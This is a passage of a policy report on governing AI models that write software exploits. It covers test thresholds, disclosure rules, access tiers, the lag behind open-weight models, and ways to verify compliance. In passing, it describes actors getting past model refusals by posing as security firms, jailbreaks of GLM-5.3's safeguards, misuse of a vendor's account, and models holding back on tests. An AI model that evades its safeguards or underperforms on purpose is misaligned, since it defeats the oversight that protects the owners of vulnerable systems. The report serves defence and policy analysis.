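3. Testers switch off the safeguards, record the exact version of the model, and use the best scaffold that they or the developer can supply. They also report what the model does with a basic scaffold.
4. If the whole 95% interval is above the line, the model is covered. If the whole interval is below it, the model is exempt for six months. In between, or if the testers find signs that the model is holding back, the model counts as covered while they run a larger test, which they must finish within 30 days.
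5. A new version of the model, or a new scaffold that makes it much better at attack, requires a new test.
6. Nobody may run the test with a route to outside systems. Testers must monitor it live, be able to stop it at once, and report any escape to the owner of the affected system and to the other parties within 24 hours.

With 160 tasks, scores between about 18% and 32% would count as doubtful. Under the clause, doubtful scores count against the developer, because most errors in a machine-graded exploit test make a model look weaker than it is. Some harmless models would therefore have to wait an extra month. That is a real burden on their developers, but a modest one compared with the months that defenders may need to fix what a dangerous model could exploit.

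Governments could test such a threshold before writing it into a treaty. They could give the same ten models to three institutes, each with its own scaffold and secret tasks, and have each record its verdicts before seeing the others'. Over the following year, they could pay outside teams, working in sealed environments, to build scaffolds that raise an exempt model above the threshold. If the institutes agreed on at least nine of the ten models and no outside team got an exempt model well above 25%, the measurement would be good enough for a law. If they disagreed on three or four, or a cheap scaffold took an exempt model from 10% to 40%, legislators would do better to cover every model above a compute threshold and accept that many of them would be harmless.

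## What developers would have to disclose, and to whom

A capability threshold has no effect if governments don't know which models might have reached it. At first, only the developer knows that it is training a large model, how well the model writes exploits and what its staff use it for. A treaty could require the developer to disclose this information to others at several points, beginning before training ends. The deadlines in the table come from existing rules and one American proposal, because no treaty sets any yet.

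| What the developer reports | Who would receive it | How soon | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large training run | Home government, then the international body | Within two weeks (EU law) | Timing and size of the company's next model |
| Test results | Home government in full, other parties and the public in summary | Before release (EU Code), or on release for the public (ARI's proposal) | Scaffolds and attack methods |
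| Safeguards | Home government and outside evaluators | Before release (EU Code) | Ways around the filters |
| Use inside the company | Home government, in confidence | Every three months (California law) | Abilities of unreleased models |
| Incidents | Owner of the affected system, home government, then other parties | 2 to 15 days (EU Code) | Unfixed flaws in the victim's systems |
| Flaws the model finds | The software's maker | No general deadline | Working exploits |

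### Notice that a model exists

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a training run passing the Act's compute threshold, or of learning that it will. American federal law imposes no such duty. The June White House order only lets developers ask officials whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model. ARI would cover companies that train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These thresholds would limit the burden to a few rich companies but miss a small firm that retrains someone else's open-weight model to write exploits.

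The notice can be short, covering only who is training the model, where, and when they expect to finish. The date would be useful to competitors and the location to thieves, so the home government could keep both confidential until an inspection is due. A better scaffold can also take an existing model over the threshold, so developers should have to report, within days, any of their own test results that put a model near the threshold.

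### Test results and safeguards

Developers could give the public and the other parties the score, its margin of error, the exact version tested and whether the safeguards were on. Knowing that a model ran its own code on 18 of 41 flaws doesn't help anyone write an exploit. Only the home government would also get the transcripts and the scaffold, which it needs to check the score, because the transcript of a successful run is almost an exploit in itself.

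Safeguards need similar treatment. Developers can safely tell customers which kinds of filter a model has and how often testers got past them, but not the exact settings at which a filter blocks a request, because those would show an attacker what gets through.

### What outside evaluators get today

A government can also learn about a model from independent evaluators, if the developer gives them enough access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this access into three levels. At the lowest level, evaluators can question the model, including a version without refusal training, and get basic information about it. At the middle level, they can also retrain it on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers. At the highest level, they can examine and change its internal workings and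 read the company's full test reports.

The study rates how much time evaluators get on a scale from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 days, and those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. The researchers also found no case in which outsiders had the highest level of access to a closed model. Evaluators often could not verify what the company told them. The study relied on public information from before January 2026, so some private arrangements may have been more generous.

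In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and find the obvious dangers, but they usually can't build a new scaffold or repeat a failed run.

More access also carries risks. Evaluators can use the probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and those who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. A malicious evaluator could use the version without refusals in an attack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, issuing temporary accounts and logging what evaluators do. They consider the middle level of access clearly feasible. A treaty should probably require it, because evaluators who can retrain a model can check whether it is performing below its ability in tests.

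### Use inside the company

A model can do harm before its release, as happened at Hugging Face. California requires large developers to send its emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and a model could break into many companies without causing nearly that much harm.

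ARI proposes confidential quarterly filings, plus a notice within four business days of any important change, modelled on what American companies must tell their shareholders. The filings would cover how much of a company's AI research its own models do. This would give the government warning that hacking ability might soon rise quickly, though the filings would not measure that ability. IFP, an American think tank, describes a scenario in which automated research brings jumps as large as the one to Mythos every week or even every day, which would make a quarterly report out of date before anyone had read it.

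The filings would be valuable to rivals because they would show what a company's unreleased models can do. The company's home government should hold the filings, and the international body could get a yearly summary that combines information from several companies.

### Incidents

Developers that have signed the EU's Code have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, and 10 or 15 for other serious harm. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These deadlines suit a regulator investigating an incident, but they are too long for the victim. At Hugging Face, a report on the fifth day could have arrived just as the intrusion ended.

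The developer should therefore warn the owner of the affected system as soon as it notices the intrusion. It could give its home government a few basic facts within 24 hours and a full account later. That government would pass the facts to other parties whose networks might be at risk, and Washington and Beijing would need a direct channel for this. In the early warning, the developer should identify the systems the agents reached but withhold how they got in until the owner has fixed the weakness.

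Companies will report more if honest reporting doesn't bring heavy penalties. Under a long-running American scheme, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to NASA can usually avoid a penalty. ARI similarly wants no developer to be punished for a truthful disclosure alone, though the company would still be liable for any harm. IFP also asks Congress to protect whistleblowers. Without them, a regulator might never hear of an incident that a company decided to hide.

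The definition of an incident must also allow for legitimate research. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of ten American state bills protected researchers who use AI to look for flaws. A Michigan bill counts any cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" among its critical risks. A developer worried about such a rule might cut off researchers whose requests look like attacks, even when the system's owner has asked for the test.

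### Telling the software's maker

Reports about flaws need separate rules, because attackers could use a list of unfixed flaws. Security researchers already have a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and both agree when to publish. If the maker doesn't answer, the finder can go to a coordinator, often a national cyber agency. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the NSA and British, Dutch and Japanese agencies, advises organisations on setting this up. According to CPO Magazine, it recommends that organisations promise researchers who act in good faith that they will not face hacking charges, and state how long researchers must keep a flaw secret.

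A deadline gives slow software makers a reason to hurry. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, has traditionally given makers 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the team will allow 60 days from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028. A big software company can probably meet the shorter deadlines, but a few volunteers may not. Cybersecurity Dive reports that open-source developers feel overwhelmed by AI-generated bug reports, some of them startlingly accurate. According to SecPod's *What Happens After Mythos Finds a Vulnerability*, Anthropic has people review its model's findings before sending them on, which at least spares the maintainers false alarms.

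Sometimes it helps to tell a few people besides the maintainers about a flaw before the fix is released. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work on critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The maintainers wrote the fixes while firms such as Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many sites, prepared to block attacks. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since drawn a five-stage plan from this experience, under which the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. The maintainers, who know the code best, therefore also control who could leak the flaw.

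The only global agreement on the subject is much vaguer. In 2015 a group of UN experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for states. Under one of them, states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. It doesn't specify whom the finder should tell or how soon, and it doesn't forbid a government from keeping a flaw secret for its own hackers to use. The United States and China can both claim to follow it, although their rules differ greatly.

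### How the United States decides what to keep

When an American agency learns of a zero-day, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose it. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) lists ten departments and agencies on the review board, including the Treasury, Commerce and the CIA. The NSA, which has its own hackers, runs the secretariat. The charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

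The US government has published little about how many software flaws it discloses or keeps. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence, counts 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal year 2023. Ten had come up for review in earlier years, so the government had presumably kept them until 2023. The office did not know how many of the 39 had since been patched. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* notes that the government didn't reveal how many flaws it had kept. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 39 were nearly all the flaws it knew about or a small share.

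Models that find flaws by the thousand would strain this process, because a board that debates each flaw can handle dozens a year, but hardly thousands. In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argue that the process has to change for this reason. Daniel was the White House's cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama.

In July the White House (2026) also launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects flaws found with AI, ranks them and helps get them fixed. Participation is voluntary. Gold Eagle reports flaws to the makers of the affected software through an existing platform for coordinated disclosure, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said the government had oversold Gold Eagle but that it could help organisations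 decide what to patch first.

The June order made the NSA one of the agencies that set up the clearinghouse. There is no public evidence that American hackers have used a flaw from Gold Eagle. But when Gold Eagle launched, the government had not explained what confidentiality rules applied to the flaws it received, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Foreign software makers and governments have little reason to trust this arrangement.

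### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies doing business there to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovery (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023, *Sleight of hand*). Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not publish code that shows how to exploit it. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* adds that the rule forbids telling foreign entities about flaws, though the rule's text makes an exception for the product's maker.

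The ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and the national emergency-response centre. The centre's partners can also see them, and these include a contractor for the Chinese military and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. Chinese hackers can therefore learn of a flaw before the maker has fixed it.

China has apparently punished at least one company that was slow to report. In late 2021 a researcher at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a vast number of programs, and told the volunteers who maintain it, which is standard practice in coordinated disclosure. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) reports that the ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months, apparently because the company had not reported the flaw to it directly and promptly.

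The evidence suggests that spies use the reports, but it is incomplete. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), written for the US Congress, states that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more zero-days after the rule took effect and called the rule the "likely" cause, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that Microsoft had less than a year of data. The ministry also has its own database, and 151 companies supply it with at least 1,955 flaws a year. That arrangement is separate from the 2021 rule, so attacks that draw on it are not evidence of the rule's effects. The path from the compulsory reports to the spies is well documented, but none of these sources traces a particular attack to a particular report.

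### Does disclosure help defenders more than rivals?

Publicly disclosing what a model can do mostly helps defenders, who can use its test scores to decide how quickly they must patch. Attackers gain little from the scores. Disclosure may encourage rivals to invest more by showing them that the ability is possible, but they would probably have assumed so anyway. Secrecy can also make rivals overreact. In the late 1950s, American politicians feared a "missile gap" and the United States rushed to build missiles, although the Soviet Union had very few.

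Whether a government should disclose a software flaw or keep it secret depends largely on how often two parties find the same one. A spy agency can safely keep and exploit a flaw that nobody else will find, but if a rival is about to find it, secrecy leaves the agency's own country exposed to attack.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart, estimated that outsiders discovered about 6% of the flaws behind a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits in a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, used public bug records that same year and put the figure at 15 to 20%. Both rates come from a time when people did the searching. Models trained in similar ways and given the same code should find more of the same flaws. In the PHP case, the security firm Calif found one critical flaw with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found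 the same flaw and a second one that OpenAI's coalition was also handling. One case can't establish a rate, but researchers could measure it by giving several models the same programs and counting the flaws that more than one of them finds. If the overlap reached a third or more, keeping flaws secret would be hard to justify even for a government that cared only about its own networks.

### A thousand flaws in shared software

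Suppose an American company's model finds 1,000 flaws in browsers, operating systems and open-source libraries used in both the American and Chinese blocs. If the software's makers can fix 200 a month, fixing them all would take five months, and the average wait for a fix would be two and a half months.

Under national reporting, the company gives all 1,000 flaws to the American government, which passes 970 to the software makers and keeps 30. Those 30 remain unfixed in American hospitals as well as Chinese ones. If Chinese models find a fifth of them within a year, China can use six against the United States. China would likewise keep some of the flaws its own models find and pass on the rest. A thief who copied the American database in the first week would get nearly a thousand unfixed flaws.

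Under joint reporting, an international body receives the list of software flaws and shares it with both governments. Neither government can keep a flaw secret from the other, but each can use any flaw on the list to attack until the software's maker has fixed it and owners have installed the fix. This gives both a reason to attack early. Third countries would be the easiest targets, because they run the same software and have not seen the list.

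Under vendor-only reporting, the company tells each maker about the flaws in that maker's products and tells nobody else. This creates no central store of unfixed flaws, but China requires makers to report flaws to the government within 48 hours. If the makers responsible for 400 of the flaws do business in China and obey the rule, the Chinese government learns of 400 unfixed flaws and the American government learns of none. Vendor-only reporting also fails when nobody maintains a program any more.

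Reporting to the makers is still the best of the three options if the treaty requires China to exempt the reported flaws from its rule and the United States to keep them from the NSA. Governments would get the number of flaws, their severity and the products affected, but no technical details until a fix is out or attacks have begun. For abandoned software, a coordinator with no ties to an intelligence agency could find someone to write the fix. Developers could give evidence of what they had reported without revealing the flaws, for example with cryptographic fingerprints like those Anthropic published in April.

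Under any of the three arrangements, the makers should first fix the flaws for which the model could write a working exploit. If there are 200 of these, the makers can fix them all in the first month without an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

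## Who should have access, and how long restriction holds

Fixing the most dangerous flaws first protects people only if attackers don't yet have a model that can find the same flaws. Access rules try to keep exploit-writing models from attackers while defenders use them. Judging by the evidence to December 2026, they work for roughly four to seven months, until anyone can download an open-weight model about as good.

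### The parts of an access rule

A developer that wants to give access only to defenders can check a company's registration and an employee's passport, but it also needs to know who controls the company. A spy agency can set up a security firm with a real office and real staff. The spies of 2025 got past the model's refusals partly by claiming to work for security firms, without having to set one up.

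Even a verified customer doesn't need every ability the model has. A hospital has to know which of its machines lack a fix, while a firm hired to test the hospital's defences may need working exploits. Access tiers let the developer give each customer only what its job requires. The permission should also name the systems the customer may attack, because running an exploit is a legitimate test on the customer's own server but a crime on somebody else's.

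Once a customer has access, the developer needs logs to notice misuse and a way to close the account within minutes. The logs will contain unfixed flaws, so few people should be able to read them, and the developer should delete them after a set time. If the developer closes a defender's account by mistake, the defender needs a quick appeal because it may be responding to an attack.

All this assumes that the weights stay on the developer's servers. An access rule therefore has to include security standards for the weights, and a separate rule has to cover when a developer may publish them.

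### Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself chose the first members of Project Glasswing. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) reports that the members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and that Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. Most members maintained software that many others rely on, so one fix could protect millions of people who had no access to the model.

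On 22 May, Anthropic reported that about 50 members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

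In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. The second complaint is fair, but the first is a little harsh because many of the reports were only weeks old and maintainers normally get 90 days. Schneier also denies that the model is better than others at finding flaws. He may be right, but it far outperformed the others at exploiting them in the ExploitBench results.

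On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that they work in industries such as power, water and healthcare, and that each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools like these. Giving two hundred members access is a good way to reach widely used software, but it leaves out most of the people who have to keep that software running safely.

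### OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders

OpenAI lets defenders apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, so they can look for flaws, analyse malicious software and check patches. The model still blocks password theft and attacks on other people's systems. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which will also carry out authorised attacks on a network to test its defences. People with the most permissive access must use a login method that resists phishing, so a stolen password isn't enough to get into their accounts.

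When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, it was more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not meant to be much more capable. Anyone who bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards would therefore have had roughly the same capabilities as vetted users. The version OpenAI released in June was also better at hacking, scoring 39.5% on ExploitGym against 26% for GPT-5.5. ExploitGym measures whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits that run code. After the June release, bypassing the public model's safeguards no longer gave an attacker everything vetted users had. Tiers based on ability are therefore safer than tiers based only on how permissive the model is.

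OpenAI's June announcement, *Daybreak* (2026), also extended the programme to defenders who would never apply. Security companies can build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into the products they sell, but their customers get no direct access to the model. A small hospital that buys one of these products could benefit without proving anything to OpenAI. The company had also set up trusted-access partnerships with six countries and with EU bodies such as ENISA.

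OpenAI reports far more repairs than Anthropic's 75, but the figures aren't comparable, because OpenAI's customers were mostly repairing their own code and its total isn't broken down by severity. Its Codex Security tool had scanned more than 30,000 collections of code since March. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic check had counted over 500,000 as fixed. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, which works with open-source volunteers, is a closer comparison. Its first five-day sprint found hundreds of possible flaws, and the maintainers accepted dozens of patches. Neither company has shown how many break-ins its programme prevented.

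### Microsoft's common baseline for customer checks

Someone whom OpenAI turns away can apply to another developer with looser checks. Microsoft wants governments to close this gap with a common baseline for "Know Your Customer" checks, a banking term for finding out whose money a bank handles. Governments would agree on what should trigger closer scrutiny of a customer. Companies would then have to verify the customer and the person who ultimately owns or controls it (the "beneficial owner"), monitor what the customer does, and keep records. They could share information about suspicious customers under legal protection.

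The checks would apply to elevated access to dangerous abilities and to computing power on the scale needed for frontier models. The check on computing power would probably miss an attacker who rents only enough chips to run a downloaded model, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A rule against misuse would need a much lower threshold, or it would have to depend on what customers do with the chips.

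Banks have verified their customers' identities for decades, and criminals still open accounts through front companies and under stolen names. But the checks slow criminals down and leave records that investigators can use. Similar checks would be worth having for AI for the same reasons, though they would be hard on independent researchers, who may have no company to verify. A common baseline should let a university or an open-source foundation vouch for these researchers. It should also let people challenge the information that companies share about them, since one mistaken report could otherwise block a researcher from every model.

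### Kimi K3 in July 2026

These checks matter much less once anyone can download an equally good model for free. On 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and before it published the weights, the British and American institutes measured how close that point was.

According to the institutes' assessment on NIST's website, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The best closed models also ran their own code on about 20 of the 41 targets, while K3 did so on none.

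K3 did better on The Last Ones, where it completed one takeover in ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the best American models reached 28.5 and GLM-5.2 reached 11. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

The institutes called the results preliminary. They ran only a few of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and K3's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone. A model that scores 0 out of 41 could still have a true success rate of up to about 9%. The simulated network had a planted way in and nobody defending it, and the testers gave the model its initial foothold. The closed models ran without their usual safeguards.

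Irregular, a private evaluator, came to a similar view. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3 solved none of the tasks in Irregular's hardest set but was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks.

### The gap by December

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the British institute AISI, put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it matched a model nearly seven months older. A full run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, against $85 with the closed models.

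In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a free competitor, but experiments by Epoch AI support their finding. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that in these experiments GLM-5.3 compromised six recent releases of Firefox for about $1,000 of computing, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

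In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to reach Mythos Preview's level within 6 to 12 months. If Fasano and colleagues are right, one open-weight model reached that level in less than three months.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new simulated networks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures. On a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, where the model started from outside the network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Both failed all twelve attempts on the hardest network, Zero Energy. With so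 few attempts, small differences mean little, and AISI didn't test exploit-writing separately.

| Evidence | Open-weight model | What it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview, in kind of ability | 4 to 5 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
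| AISI, new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4.5 months |

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, gives the figure for Epoch AI's index. The lag in the last row is measured to the launch of K3.1 Pro, but attackers who wanted to run their own copy had to wait for the weights, so for them the lag was nearly five months. Five months is a reasonable central estimate overall, although the lag could shrink again, as it did between 2025 and 2026.

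Even if the lag between closed and open-weight models stays the same, open-weight models will become more dangerous as closed models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken over Zero Energy. If the lag holds, an open-weight model will be able to do the same during 2027.

### Is five months enough?

Suppose vetted defenders get a model on day 0 and anyone can download a comparable one on day 150. The defenders take 30 days to find a serious flaw in software that hospitals use, and another 30 to confirm and report it. The maintainers need 14 days to write the patch, which is Anthropic's average for serious flaws, so it comes out on day 74. From then on, half of the remaining unpatched machines get the patch every 55 days, roughly the pace Verizon found for flaws attackers were already using.

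By day 150, 76 days after the patch, 62% of machines have the fix (1 − 0.5^(76/55)). An attacker who downloads the open model and immediately finds the same flaw can break into the other 38%.

The second column of results shows a faster repair programme, in which reporting takes 7 days instead of 30 and half of the machines still without the fix receive it every 14 days.

| When the open model arrives | Machines fixed, slow repair | Machines fixed, fast repair |
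|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0% | 36% |
| 4 months | 44% | 97% |
| 5 months | 62% | 99% |
| 7 months | 82% | Over 99% |
| 9 months | 92% | Over 99% |

Faster repair makes more difference than a longer lag. A four-month restriction with fast repair protects more machines than a nine-month one with slow repair. Browsers and cloud services can be repaired at the fast pace, but repairs to hospital scanners and factory controllers are probably slower than even the rate in the slow column.

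The example also follows only one flaw. Anthropic's May figures implied nearly 3,900 serious flaws in the open-source projects it had scanned. If it could report 500 a month, the last reports would go out after almost eight months. By then, attackers would have had an equally good model for three months. That is another reason to start with the flaws that the model can exploit.

Fixing flaws becomes riskier once the open model is out, because attackers can use the time between a fix's publication and its delivery to users, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Software makers should use the months of restriction to shorten that time as well as to fix flaws.

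If repairs are slow, a lag of less than about two and a half months would favour the case against restriction. No machine would have the fix when attackers got the model, and most defenders would have gone without the model in the meantime. A lag of more than about eight and a half months would favour restriction, because at least 90% of machines would be safe by the time attackers got the model. The actual lag falls between the two, which is long enough to justify restriction for software that updates quickly, but owners of old equipment will need other protection. Any restriction should end when an open-weight model catches up.

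### How restriction can fail early

The lag measures how long an ability takes to reach everybody, but a few attackers will get it sooner. Some will use a defender's account, as outsiders did to reach Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. The developer can close such an account once it notices the misuse, so logging and quick revocation limit the damage.

Stolen weights are much worse, because nobody can revoke them. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. A spy agency would keep a stolen model to itself, so its victims might never learn that the restriction had failed. Against the most capable states, the real lag may be close to zero, whatever published comparisons show. If a developer withholds a model from the public but protects its weights poorly, it mainly keeps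 the model from weaker attackers.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's skill by training its own model on the answers. American officials accuse Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that copying might explain why K3 was weaker at hacking. That would make sense if Fable's safeguards had blocked most hacking questions, leaving few answers to copy. But Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total when K3 came out, which left little time for copying. Copying also can't be the only way to gain these skills, because Moonshot traced much of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability to security material in its own training data. Limiting how many questions an account may ask would slow copying but would not stop a company from developing the same ability itself.

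Attackers can also try to get a public model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic was testing its own models in that comparison, and Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June. The more important difference is that Anthropic could update its safeguards for every user, which it did within weeks by training a new filter. Z.ai can improve GLM-5.3, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

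### When a developer may publish the weights

Moonshot's own rule is that its open models should not extend the limits of what any model can do in hacking, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The company removed security-related material from two stages of training, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

On Moonshot's own test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws, a version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the version the company released solved 81%. The earlier K3 had solved only 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the material therefore lowered the score by 9.5 points, but the new training as a whole still raised it by almost 48. Most of the hacking ability evidently comes with general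 coding skill.

Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so an attacker who wanted a higher-scoring model could download that one instead. One company's restraint achieves little if its competitors don't share it. The three-month rule also sets no fixed limit on danger, so if closed models become twice as dangerous, it lets open models become just as dangerous.

Some people would object to any delay. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, thinks this is overstated and that companies shouldn't publish dangerous abilities at all. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in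 a week and a hospital can't. Both have a point, but a delay would only have made Hugging Face wait for the next model, not taken GLM-5.2 away.

A workable rule could require testers to remove a model's safeguards and briefly retrain it on security material before publication, because anyone who downloads it can do the same. If the model stayed below the capability threshold, the developer could publish it at once. Otherwise, the developer would offer it only on its own servers for four months, with customer checks, while defenders used it to find and fix flaws.

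In the example above, waiting four more months would extend the lag from five months to nine and raise the share of fixed machines from 62% to 92% if repair is slow. The developer would keep its customers during the wait, and independent researchers would eventually get the weights. But the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so the Chinese government would have to enforce the rule.

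## Whether compliance can be checked without exposing secrets

A four-month delay before publishing a model's weights would be fairly easy to check, because a developer can't publish weights in secret. Most other rules on exploit-writing models concern what happens on a company's or government's computers. An inspector with unlimited access to those computers could answer almost any question about compliance, but would also see the weights, the customers' data and a list of unfixed flaws.

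*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study from July 2025 by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a tradeoff between transparency and security in checking compliance. One of its examples is Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack him.

Inspectors would have to establish four things about exploit-writing models:

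1. Nobody has an undeclared model above the capability threshold.
2. The model in use is the one that the testers examined.
3. Only permitted people are using it.
4. Nobody has stolen its weights.

Inspectors can examine a declared model directly, but not a secret model or a stolen copy they don't know about. No amount of evidence can fully prove that neither exists.

### Which methods are ready

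*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of checks: security features built into AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could eventually catch violations without the others, so a cheat would have to get past all six. The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but a cheat could probably evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

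Harack and colleagues similarly judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort. Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware methods in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that the ones a treaty needs most were the least mature. The table covers the main methods, including some tested since then.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness, December 2026 |
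|---|---|---|
| Declarations, site visits and interviews | Whether a known site matches its records | In use under other treaties |
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Whistleblower schemes | Secret projects and false records | In use in other fields |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Feasible, but no international one exists |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Starting for some Nvidia customers |
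| Sealed tests | A model's score, without revealing the model or the test | Demonstrated on a small scale |
| Network taps and re-running of requests | Which model produced an answer | Prototype |
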